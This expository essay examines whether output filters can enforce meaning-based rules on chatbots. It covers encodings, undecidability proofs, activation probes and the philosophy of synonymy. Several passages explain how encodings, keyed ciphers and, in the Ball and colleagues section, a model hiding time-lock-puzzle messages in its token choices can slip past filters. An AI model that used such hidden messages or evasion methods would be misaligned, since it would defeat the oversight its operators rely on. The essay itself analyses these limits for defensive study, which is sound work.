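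The order of the steps can change the result. Many programs use another Unicode procedure, NFKC, to replace stylistic variants such as bold mathematical letters with ordinary ones. NFKC and the look-alike table convert some characters differently. The software developer paultendo counted 31 of these conflicts in an earlier version of the data (*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*). One is the long s of old books, ſ, which NFKC turns into s and the look-alike table turns into f. A filter that applies NFKC first turns "ſecret" into "secret", but one that applies the look-alike table first gets "fecret" and misses the word.

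Converting text to lower case and decoding base64 conflict in the same way. The string c2VjcmV0 decodes to "secret", but its lower-case form, c2vjcmv0, decodes to "sk" followed by gibberish. A filter must therefore decode base64 before it converts text to lower case.

To decode base64, the software also has to know where it starts and stops, as Holmes pointed out. Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, lets users specify in a rule where to start decoding and how many bytes to decode (*base64_decode and base64_data*, in the Snort manual). *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for base64, forbids line breaks unless another standard calls for them. Some email standards do, so an email filter has to remove line breaks first or they may split a trace in two.

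A filter can't recognise base64 by its characters alone. The word "noon", for example, is valid base64, although it doesn't decode to readable text. The safest course is to check the original text and every plausible decoding, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Stacked encodings

People can encode a text more than once, for example by shifting the letters and then applying base64. Kaplan and Kay proved that two transducers applied in sequence can be combined into one, so a pattern filter can cover any particular sequence of encodings. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each added layer. With ten encodings, there are 10 sequences of one layer, 100 of two and 1,000 of three, or 1,110 in all. Allowing a fourth layer brings the total to 11,110.

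Some combinations of encodings are duplicates, since two successive letter shifts equal a single shift or none. Others need several patterns each. In text encoded twice in base64, a word can fall in nine positions, because the pattern of blocks repeats every nine bytes. With three layers there are 27 positions.

A filter can handle text that has been encoded in base64 several times by decoding it repeatedly. Each layer makes the text about a third longer, so 1,000 characters can hold at most about two dozen layers, and a program can remove them one at a time until nothing is left to decode. Letter shifts have no such stopping point, because every text is a shifted version of some other text, so the program has to try all 25 shifts and check each result.

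### Rules that apply to their own output

The image theorem covers a fixed number of passes by a transducer, but not a rule that can keep changing its own output. Kaplan and Kay give the example of a rule that inserts "ab" between an a and a b. Starting from "ab", it produces "aabb", then "aaabbb", and so on, generating every string of a's followed by the same number of b's.

No finite-state automaton accepts exactly this set. Suppose one has 100 states. Among the 101 strings of 1 to 101 a's, at least two must leave it in the same state. It then processes whatever follows in the same way for both, so if it accepts the first string followed by the matching number of b's, it also accepts the second followed by the wrong number. A filter could block any run of a's followed by any run of b's, but that would also block "aab", which the rule never produces. Koo and colleagues also handle languages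 of this kind, using automata with a stack, a memory that can grow as the machine reads.

Even a rule that never changes a text's length can cause this problem. *Combining Insertion and Deletion in RNA-editing Preserves Regularity* (2012) gives the example of a rule that turns "ba" into "ab". Each string has finitely many rearrangements, so a program can list them all. But applied freely to "ab", "abab", "ababab" and so on, the rule again produces equal runs of a's and b's, along with other strings, and no finite-state pattern matches exactly this set.

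Many practical rules avoid the problem. *Forgotten Islands of Regularity in Phonology* gives two conditions that together are enough for a finite-state transducer to apply a set of rules: no rule rewrites text it has just produced, and the rules form a finite sequence. Most pronunciation rules that linguists write meet both conditions.

If replacement rules can apply anywhere in a string, in any order and any number of times, it may be impossible to compute whether they can turn one given string into another. This question is called the word problem. Emil Post and Andrey Markov proved independently in 1947 that no program can answer it correctly for every finite list of rules and every pair of strings. This is because such rules can imitate a computer, with a string representing the contents of its memory and each replacement carrying out part of a step. A program that solved the word problem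 could therefore tell whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

If the rules never change a string's length, the problem is solvable because there are only finitely many strings to search. The search may still be impractical. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lower-case letters, and a short list of rules can implement a binary counter, which makes even the shortest sequence of rewrites between two strings exponentially long.

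Despite these results, a filter's designer can choose a useful list of rules that is easy to work with. With some lists, such as one that reduces repeated letters to a single letter, every chain of replacements on a text eventually stops, and always at the same string whatever the order. That string is the text's canonical form. To compare two texts, the software applies the rules to both until nothing changes, then checks whether the results match.

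### Translation and paraphrase

A filter can cover some paraphrases exactly. A transducer can replace words with listed synonyms, so a developer with a thesaurus can extend a filter from "party" to "celebration" and "bash". But "bash" can also mean "hit", and "hit" can mean "success". If the developer counts every synonym of a synonym as a synonym, the filter blocks all five words, and the chatbot can't tell Dana that a product launch was a success.

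Free paraphrase doesn't follow a fixed list of replacements. A colleague could write "Keep Friday evening free, and try to look surprised", which gives away the party without using a synonym for any word in the original sentence except "Friday". To build a transducer for this, a developer would first have to specify which sentences count as paraphrases of which others, and no fixed list can do that.

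Translation is more regular, but it can require unlimited memory. In the clause "that Dana lets the intern help the cook decorate the room", the verbs come in the order "lets", "help", "decorate". German puts them at the end in reverse: *dass Dana den Praktikanten dem Koch das Zimmer schmücken helfen lässt*. A machine that translates from left to right must store all three verbs before it can write the first. With 1,000 possible verbs, it needs a billion states to remember three of them in order, and each further verb multiplies that number by 1,000. Tree transducers, which work on the grammatical structure of a sentence, can reorder its parts more easily. But for most of the main types, two transducers that run in sequence can't always be combined into one, so a developer can't rely on combining them to handle stacked rewritings.

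In practice, people rarely nest more than a few verbs, and messages have a maximum length. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 characters, so any set of them is regular, including the set of all translations of a forbidden sentence. The practical obstacles are the size of the automaton and the lack of a complete list to build it from.

A developer can instead translate every output into English with a model before the filter checks it. The English text resembles a canonical form, but the model may translate "fête" in "La fête a lieu vendredi" as "party" one time and "celebration" the next. The filter may catch many more translations this way, but the developer can no longer prove that it catches them all.

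## Proofs that meaning cannot be checked from the output alone

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter, whether it uses patterns or a trained model, can enforce a rule about meaning without errors. Their main results concern outputs that are computer programs, codes that the receiver can decode but the filter can't, and messages that a model hides in ordinary-looking text. The mathematics is sound in each case, but the assumptions fit some real systems much better than others.

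### Programs and Rice's theorem

Chatbots often write code, and rules about code usually concern what it does when run. Suppose the office chatbot writes small programs for the staff, and the rule forbids any program that would email Dana the party invitation. The set of forbidden programs is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can take any program, always finish, and correctly report whether it would email Dana the invitation.

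To see why, imagine a filter that always gets this right. Take any program Q and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate Q, without letting it send anything.
2. If the simulation ends, email Dana the invitation.

The new program emails Dana if and only if Q eventually stops. We could therefore use the filter's verdict on it to determine whether Q stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

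In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the general case. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Glukhov and colleagues apply this to filters. If a provider permits some kinds of program behaviour and forbids others, the set of permitted programs is undecidable. The full set P of permitted texts is also undecidable, because it is easy to check whether a text is a valid program, so an algorithm for P would also decide which programs are permitted.

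Rice's original theorem is about the results a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning any. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the theorem for the actions a program performs, such as sending an email. They also prove that, if a model can produce every string, an exact filter (one with no missed texts and no false alarms) exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable. The set of texts containing a phrase from a banned list is decidable, so it has an exact filter. For an undecidable set, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because a developer could make a filter with finitely many errors exact by adding a list of corrections. Guard models have the same limit because they are programs too.

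Some rules about truth are also undecidable. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic, so no filter can block every false one and pass every true one. But Amer and colleagues point out that an algorithm can separate true statements from false ones if they use addition without multiplication. A rule about meaning can therefore be decidable if its subject is narrow enough.

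### Finite texts and finite machines

Real chatbots have a maximum output length, so the forbidden set is finite. Any finite set is decidable, because a program can store the right answer for each text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real machines for this reason. Storing the answers would be impractical, because 95 printable characters allow about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ texts of 1,000 characters. Someone would also have to find the answers, and Amer and colleagues show that if a rule is undecidable for texts of unlimited length, no single algorithm can produce the exact filter for every length limit.

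Real computers also have limited memory. Without new input, a program running in a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A checker could in principle run the program until one of these happens, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this could take a very long time. Glukhov and colleagues cite the long-standing difficulty of detecting computer viruses as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice.

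Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the rule. A checker can decide whether a program emails Dana within its first million steps by running it for that long in isolation. A developer can also let the program run under a monitor that stops it just before it emails Dana. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if it sees every action and can stop each one, even though no filter could have predicted the email from the code. This doesn't help when the harm lies in the text itself, because a monitor that controls the chatbot's messages to Dana still has to judge whether a message gives away the party.

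Glukhov and colleagues summarise their result as showing that filtering text by its meaning is undecidable, but their proof covers only texts that describe programs, and most chatbot answers aren't programs. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a recipient to do something harmful, but they assume a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that their theorem is not about persuasion, and it has little to do with a person reading an ordinary message such as "The party is on Friday."

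Even where undecidability applies, a filter's errors may be rare. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers may be unable to find the unverifiable cases reliably, so requiring a filter to verify everything may be too strict. Amer and colleagues prove that, if the frequency with which a model produces each text is fixed, then for any error rate above zero there is a filter that misses no harmful text and blocks harmless texts less often than that rate. The filter passes the harmless texts on a finite list of common texts and blocks everything else. Somebody would have to label the list correctly, but undecidability alone gives no reason to expect a high average error.

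A filter's low average error does not protect against someone looking for the exceptions. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's ten million daily answers goes to a person trying to obtain a forbidden text, and half of these attempts succeed, the filter misses at least 500 texts a day, even if it makes no errors with other users. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the adversaries' share of uses, σ their success rate and λ the smallest loss from a success.

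### The invariance theorem

Glukhov and colleagues' second result holds for texts of limited length and doesn't involve programs. It assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the receiver can decode it. The filter has no information about which codes the receiver knows, so they require it to account for every code the receiver might know.

Let S be the finite set of all texts up to some maximum length. A bijection on S is a rule that maps each text in S to a text in S and never maps two texts to the same one, so a receiver who knows the rule can always undo it. The forbidden set F is invariant if every bijection on S maps each text in F to a text in F.

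The theorem is that an invariant F must be either empty or the whole of S, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues prove it by matching a group of forbidden texts with a group of permitted ones, but a single pair is enough:

1. Suppose F contains a text b but not a text a.
2. Let g swap a and b and leave every other text alone. This is a bijection, because applying it twice restores every text.
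3. Since b is in F, invariance puts g(b) in F.
4. But g(b) is a, which contradicts the first step.

Suppose the office chatbot can produce only four texts, and the colleagues want to forbid just the first:

1. The party is on Friday.
2. The fire drill is on Friday.
3. Lunch is at noon.
4. I am unable to answer.

Six of the 24 bijections on these texts turn the first text into the third. If Dana might know any of the 24, "Lunch is at noon" might be the party announcement in code, so the filter must block it. For the same reason, the filter must block the fire drill and the refusal, which leaves it with nothing to show in place of a blocked answer. Of the 16 subsets of the four texts, only the empty set and the full set are closed under all 24 bijections.

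Now suppose Dana's only code swaps the first two texts, and the filter is designed for that code. The classes become {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and eight subsets are closed. The filter can block the first two texts, including the fire drill notice, and pass the others, including the lunch announcement.

The theorem therefore depends on the filter lacking information about what the receiver can decode. Amer and colleagues also use this point to reconcile the theorem with their own proof that an exact filter always exists for texts of limited length. Their proof assumes a fixed set of forbidden strings, while Glukhov and colleagues let the forbidden set depend on what the receiver can decode. If the filter had access to every code Dana had, the forbidden set would be fixed and finite, and an exact filter would exist.

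Another assumption is that the model can apply any transformation the user describes. In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues thought that models might not always be able to do this unaided, but that models with tools for running code could.

### Codes that fit the secret

The premise is much stronger than it looks, because it covers every bijection, including the swap in the proof. Anyone who describes that swap has to write down both texts. A colleague who tells Dana that "Lunch is at noon" will mean "The party is on Friday" has revealed most of the secret before the chatbot writes anything.

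Suppose Dana and a colleague share a codebook of five remarks about lunch, one for each weekday on which the party could be. The codebook doesn't reveal the day, but hearing one of the remarks later does. That remark conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. A codebook can therefore communicate a short fact in innocent words. For a long text, such as a page of instructions, the codebook would have to contain the whole page, and anyone who had it would not need the chatbot.

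Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that real users usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, so users would need a transformation they could choose without knowing what the model would write.

Most bijections are also too complicated for anyone to use. Even for strings of 20 lower-case letters, specifying an arbitrary bijection takes about 2 × 10³⁰ bits. A more realistic premise would count only decoders that have a short description and run quickly.

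If a decoder may be at most 1,000 bits long, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ decoders, so each forbidden text has at most that many encoded forms. There are about 10¹⁴¹⁵ strings of 1,000 letters, so a rule no longer has to forbid all strings or none. It can forbid a great many texts in all their encoded forms and still permit most strings.

As with single-character edits, the limit has to apply to the whole chain of rewritings, because enough short, fast steps can turn any text into any other.

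### Ciphers with a secret key

The original conclusion still holds for texts no longer than the key. A sender can encrypt "party" by moving its letters forward 8, 1, 19, 23 and 5 places in the alphabet, going back to a after z, to get "xbkqd". Someone who has those five numbers can move the letters back and read "party". But moving them back 12, 7, 23, 14 and 22 places gives "lunch", and some set of five numbers gives any other five-letter word. If the sender picks the numbers at random and uses them only once, this is a one-time pad, and even unlimited computing power can't recover the word from "xbkqd" alone.

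For longer texts, people normally use a cipher with a short key, such as 128 bits. Only the right key is likely to turn a long encrypted text into readable English, so a filter with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. At a trillion keys a second, trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys would take about 10 billion billion years, while a receiver with the key needs a fraction of a second. A keyed cipher thus has a short, fast decoder, but an observer who sees only the output still can't read the text in practice. The obstacle here is computing time, and it depends on the assumption that nobody can find a much faster method than trying the keys. Cryptographers have tested this assumption extensively for standard ciphers but haven't proved it.

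A filter could block all unreadable text without decrypting it, but this would cause false alarms on encoded pictures, passwords and files that staff have encrypted for good reasons. These would probably be tolerable in the office chatbot but less so in a programming assistant.

### Filters that see more than the output

A user who wants a coded answer normally has to ask for one. A filter that reads the request can find the code there, then decode the answer or refuse the request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their invariance theorem doesn't apply to such filters, though Rice's theorem still does. A filter that reads one conversation at a time also can't see how its answers combine with answers from elsewhere. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads each output with the conversation that led to it, including the request. Reading the request helps less if the receiver and the model already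 share a key that the filter has never seen.

Another option is to read the model's activations while it runs. Glukhov and colleagues left this out of their analysis because activations are only a proxy for content, which makes guarantees hard to establish. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tests this approach on models that hold private information. In its main scenario, a model with a patient's records talks to an insurance agent. The model may discuss the patient's current conditions and latest hospital visit, but not the rest of the medical history. Das and Fioretto trained linear probes to recognise requests for the forbidden details from the model's activations.

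On ordinary single requests to a model with 7 billion parameters, the best probe flagged every improper request and no proper ones. Llama Guard 4 also flagged every improper request, but it flagged 76% of the proper ones too. The probe took about 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 381 for Llama Guard.

Das and Fioretto then told a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to shift every letter of its answers by three places in the alphabet, following an example from Glukhov and colleagues. The probes were still highly accurate in all but the earliest layers, though they separated proper from improper requests by a slightly smaller margin.

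This is evidence that an improper request can still be detected when the answer is encoded, but it is weak evidence about whether a probe can read an encoded answer. The probes judge the user's request before the model replies, and that request was in plain language. A text filter that read the request would have had the same advantage. The test also covered only one model, one simple cipher and one scenario.

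The test data may also have made the task easier. The 16,000 examples for this scenario combined just 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles. Das and Fioretto made sure that no combination appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different patients. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise some of the prompts.

A company would also need to retrain its probes whenever it changed the rule or updated the model. When Das and Fioretto trained a probe on general harmful requests and tried it on the insurance scenario with another model, its accuracy exceeded 85% in only one layer. Probes trained on one model became less accurate after developers trained that model further.

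### A model that hides its message

Reading the request doesn't help a filter when the request is innocent and the model's answer conceals something. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this case, in which the filter sees both the request and the answer and may use more computing time than the model. The receiver needs only time, not a secret key, to recover what is hidden.

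The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. A sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long time to solve it. The sender picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in all. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors hardly help. The sender can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

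For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives the same answer. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves an enormous amount when t is in the billions and the primes have hundreds of digits.

Ball and colleagues build a second model, M′, from any ordinary model M whose answers vary enough. M′ replaces the random numbers that normally decide between tokens with a puzzle and a message encrypted with the puzzle's solution, both in a form that looks random. It chooses tokens with the same probabilities as M, so its answers look like M's to anyone who can't solve the puzzle in time. A receiver who has M's probabilities can recover the puzzle and the encrypted message from the text, solve the puzzle and read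 the message.

The theorem also needs a definition of harm. Ball and colleagues use a function H that scores each text, giving harmless texts zero. They think of the score as how harmful the text eventually proves to be in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can use H, and computing it may take far more time than the filter has. From H they construct a second measure, H′, which almost always agrees with H on M's answers. If a text contains a puzzle, H′ takes the hidden message into account.

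They prove that when the hidden message is harmful, H′ rates nearly all of M′'s answers as harmful. Yet any filter that runs for fewer than 2^(ελ) steps can do at most negligibly better than guessing at telling those answers from M's. Here λ is a security parameter that sets the size of the primes, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1 whose value they don't specify.

### How far the theorem reaches

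The result assumes that nobody can greatly speed up the repeated squaring without knowing p and q. Decades of experience support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A large enough quantum computer could break these puzzles. Cryptographers have designed other puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to those.

In the main version of the theorem, the receiver must do t = 2^λ squarings to read the message. If λ were only 60, a computer doing a million squarings a second would take about 37,000 years. Ball and colleagues note that a smaller t also works, but the proof then covers only filters that run for less than about t^ε steps. Suppose the receiver needs a day at the same speed and the filter runs for one second. The receiver does 86 billion squarings and the filter a million, so the bound, taken literally, covers this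 filter only if ε is at least 0.55.

A more basic limitation is that Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the measure of harm. They show that for any ordinary model there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can detect. They don't show that the ordinary model's own harmful answers are hard to detect. They note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Such a plan may well be difficult to judge because it depends on facts about the business and its clients, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of difficulty.

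In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues call the model in their companion theorem about requests contrived, and they construct the model for outputs by the same method. They argue that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a flaw that had looked theoretical cost more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take a contrived weakness seriously when someone has a motive to create it, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces models like M′.

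The theorem matters most to someone, such as a regulator, who must filter a model without knowing who built it or how it works. No efficient test of the finished text could rule out a model like M′, which supports Ball and colleagues' recommendation that auditors should have access to a model's internals. A company that runs its own model, however, can supply the random numbers itself. The model could then send a hidden message only by changing its token probabilities, which the company can inspect. The company could also have a second, trusted model reword each answer. In this construction, rewording would destroy the message, because the receiver needs the exact tokens to recover the numbers.

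Ball and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than the theorem supports, that nobody can make a powerful AI system safe by leaving the judgement to separate filters. The theorem concerns filters that must let an ordinary model's varied answers through. It doesn't rule out a much stricter filter, such as a list of approved outputs with too few entries to encode a puzzle.

Ball and colleagues' proof also leaves open whether a detector that reads activations could catch a model like M′. The probes in *NeuroFilter* detect improper requests, so they would find nothing when the request is harmless. A suitable detector would have to recognise the hidden message, or the process of encoding it, from the model's activations. Das and Fioretto didn't test for this.

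## Whether sameness of meaning can be defined

The theorems about filters start from a forbidden set, or from the codes that a receiver might know. To draw up such a set for the rule about Dana's party, someone has to decide which texts mean the same as "The party is on Friday." In the 1940s and 1950s, philosophers argued about how to define sameness of meaning. Their definitions were repeatedly too loose or too strict, partly because they wanted one relation that would serve every purpose. A filter doesn't need a definition that general, provided its designer decides whose understanding counts and for what purpose.

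### Sentences with matching parts

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap distinguished an expression's extension from its intension. The extension of "human" is the set of humans, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. The intension is what a person grasps in understanding the expression. Carnap made this exact for formal languages by using state-descriptions. Each state-description describes one way the world could be by including, for every simple sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Two sentences have the same intension if they are true in exactly the same state-descriptions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantics*).

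Suppose a language has only two simple sentences, "The party is on Friday" and "The drill is on Friday". It has four state-descriptions. "The party is on Friday" and "The party is on Friday, and the drill either is or isn't" are true in the same two, so they have the same intension.

This is too loose for reports of what people believe, because someone can believe a sentence without believing a complicated one that is logically equivalent to it. Carnap therefore added a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same structure and their corresponding parts have the same intension. "2 + 5 = 7" is isomorphic to "II + V = VII" but not to "5 + 2 = 7", which has a 5 where the first has a 2.

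Intensional isomorphism is an equivalence relation, so it would sort sentences into classes, but those classes would be too small for a filter. "They're celebrating on Friday" and "The party is on Friday" have different structures, so a filter could block the first and every sentence isomorphic to it, yet still allow the second.

The relation is also too loose in some cases. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, imagined a language with two one-word predicates for positive whole numbers. One applies to n if n is less than 3. The other applies to n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. By Fermat's Last Theorem, both apply only to 1 and 2, so swapping them produces an isomorphic sentence. But mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and before then anyone could have believed that the second predicate applied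 to some number above 2.

Church's remedy was to require that corresponding parts be synonyms, and to let people replace a word with its definition. The designer of a formal language can specify which words are synonyms, but nobody has done this for English. For his example, Church had to decide that "fortnight" is synonymous with "a period of fourteen days" and not with "a period of two weeks", because dictionaries disagreed or left the matter open. We can use Church's definition to determine whether sentences are synonymous only if we already have a list of synonymous words.

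Salmon's *Synonymy* lists Church's three candidates for strict synonymy from fine to coarse: the relation just described, convertibility under the rules of a formal calculus of functions, and logical equivalence. Salmon considers logical equivalence hopeless for describing what people believe, and thinks convertibility also conflicts with the way we talk about beliefs.

### Mates's puzzle

In 1950 Benson Mates published a short argument that seems to defeat any definition of synonymy, including Church's later one. Church restated it with a sentence about the Roman general Marius, whose seventh term as consul was very short:

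1. Suppose "a fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" are synonyms.
2. If so, swapping one for the other should never turn a true sentence into a false one.
3. Nobody doubts that whoever believes the term lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a fortnight.
4. But somebody may well doubt that whoever believes the term lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. Philosophers who study the question have entertained this kind of doubt.
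5. The swap has therefore turned a truth into a falsehood, so the two phrases are not synonyms.

The argument works for any other pair of expressions. Hilary Putnam, who used "Greek" and "Hellene", observed that, taken at face value, it implies that no two different terms are synonyms. Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, add that the puzzle arises even if nobody is confused about the words, as long as one person thinks another might be.

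Church replied with a test of translation. German has no single word for "fortnight", so the sentences in steps 3 and 4 have the same German translation. A report in German that Mates doubts one but not the other would therefore be contradictory. Church concluded that Mates's doubt must really be about two plainly different English phrases, namely whether everyone who fits the description "believes that … a fortnight" also fits the description "believes that … a period of fourteen days".

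The reply works only if the German sentence is a complete translation. A defender of Mates can deny that it is, because a translator who wanted to report the doubt would keep the English words or replace them with a clumsy pair of German ones.

Rattan and Durand offer a different solution, based on Gottlob Frege's idea that a word has a sense, or way of presenting a thing, as well as a reference. On this theory, a phrase inside a belief report refers to its ordinary sense. Inside a report about a belief report, it refers to a sense of that sense, and so on up a hierarchy. "Fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" can have the same ordinary sense but differ one level up, where Mates's doubt arises. Synonymy therefore has grades, and only expressions that agree at every level are interchangeable in every sentence. There may be few or no such expressions.

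A rule about a secret rarely needs such a strict standard of sameness. If Dana's colleagues were hiding the fact that the party is in a fortnight, "in fourteen days" would reveal it just as well. The puzzle does rule out defining two texts as the same in meaning if nobody could ever have a reason to treat them differently. A chatbot that teaches vocabulary, for example, often has a reason to treat "fortnight" and "fourteen days" differently.

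### Likeness in place of sameness

Nelson Goodman had reached a similar conclusion in 1949 without using belief reports. Goodman distrusted appeals to senses and other abstract objects, and wanted to define sameness of meaning by what words apply to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the argument runs as follows:

1. Words with the same meaning must have the same extension.
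2. That isn't enough, because "unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing and still differ in meaning.
3. The difference appears in compounds. Some pictures are unicorn-pictures and not centaur-pictures.
4. So two words have the same meaning only if they agree in extension and all their compounds do too.
5. Now take "bachelor" and "unmarried man". The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description, but it isn't an unmarried-man-description. These two compounds therefore differ in extension.
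6. Anyone can construct such a phrase for any two words, so no two words have exactly the same meaning.

An obvious objection is that step 5 brings the words themselves into the test, since a description is a piece of language. Without compounds of this type, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" might pass. Goodman accepted the conclusion but softened it by making synonymy a matter of degree. Two words that can be distinguished only by contrived compounds are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur", which can be distinguished by ordinary pictures. Embeddings measure something close to this, and both have the same drawback for anyone who wants a closed set, because a relation that comes in degrees needs a cut-off.

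### Quine on synonymy and translation

Goodman had worked out these views partly in letters to Morton White and W. V. Quine in 1947. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, made the best-known case from that exchange. The target was the idea of an analytic truth, meaning a sentence that is true because of what its words mean. The part about synonymy goes like this:

1. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, whatever "man" and "married" mean.
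2. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". To explain why it is analytic, we therefore need to explain synonymy.
3. Dictionary definitions don't help, because a lexicographer reports synonyms that people already use.
4. Perhaps synonyms are words that we can swap without changing the truth of any sentence. In a language that only describes what things are like, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass this test if they apply to the same animals, although they differ in meaning.
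5. We can make the test stricter by adding the word "necessarily". It is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried men, but not that all creatures with hearts have kidneys.
6. But "necessarily" in this sense means "analytically", which is what we set out to explain.

Quine saw no way to define any term in the circle without relying on the others, though he didn't claim that the circle was vicious in every respect. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* makes one exception. When someone introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation, it is synonymous with the longer expression because its inventor made it so. Encodings are much like these abbreviations. The base64 standard defines which strings correspond to which texts, so nobody needs a theory of meaning to say that c2VjcmV0 stands for "secret".

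H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people who have never studied philosophy agree about new examples of synonyms, so they must be tracking a real distinction even if nobody can define it without circularity. Goodman had denied grasping any such distinction, and wrote to Quine and White that he couldn't tell whether a given sentence was analytic. Grice and Strawson's argument is stronger for everyday cases, where translators and editors routinely judge whether meaning has been preserved. But defining a closed set requires settling every case, and agreement on the clear ones doesn't settle the rest.

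In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine used translation to argue for a more radical conclusion. He imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist can try the word in other situations and note when speakers agree or disagree. Quine called the range of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence its stimulus meaning. According to *Quine, Willard Van Orman*, two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning, and socially stimulus-synonymous if this holds for nearly every speaker of the language.

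The linguist might translate "gavagai" as "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are present too. Pointing doesn't distinguish between these, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first has to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet be incompatible, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

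Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no different from the sciences, where the evidence never forces a single theory, yet nobody infers that physics has no facts. Quine insisted that translation is worse off, since even a complete physics would leave the choice of translation manual open. The dispute continues, but a rule about consequences can mostly avoid it, because rival manuals of Quine's kind predict the same behaviour. If Dana books a babysitter for Friday after reading "La fête a lieu vendredi", the colleagues don't need to know which manual is correct.

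### Four working definitions

Engineers and lawyers use narrower relations than the philosophers wanted. Four of them are candidates for the relation that closure needs.

| Two texts are equivalent if … | Is it an equivalence? | Can a program compute it? | Translations | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they have the same truth conditions | Yes | For simple logic; not for first-order logic or English | Covered, once someone has expressed both texts in logic | Only after decoding |
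| a model judges that each entails the other | Reflexive (almost always) and symmetric, but not reliably transitive | Yes, with errors | Covered if the model reads both languages | Rarely covered |
| they are interchangeable for a stated purpose | Yes, if the purpose gives every text one definite result | If a program can test for the result | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |
| they let a given receiver do the same things | Yes, for one receiver at one moment | Not in general | Covered if the receiver can read them | Covered if the receiver can decode them |

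A sentence's truth conditions are what Carnap called its intension. If a language has n simple sentences and combines them only with "and", "or" and "not", a program can check whether two texts have the same truth conditions by going through all 2ⁿ state-descriptions, about a billion when n is 30. If the language also has "every" and "some", as first-order logic does, no program can do this in all cases. A sentence is logically true exactly when it is equivalent to a known logical truth, so a program that tested equivalence could also test logical truth, which Church proved impossible in 1936.

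Even where we can compute sameness of truth conditions, it lumps together texts that a filter must separate. Moschovakis points out in *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy* that it makes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" synonymous with "there are infinitely many prime numbers", because both are true in every possible situation. Suppose a company wants to keep secret the factors of its encryption key, 391. "391 = 17 × 23" and "1 + 1 = 2" are also both true in every possible situation, so a rule that forbids the first and everything with the same truth conditions would have to forbid the second. Instructions such as "Mix the two powders" cause a different problem, because they are neither true nor false.

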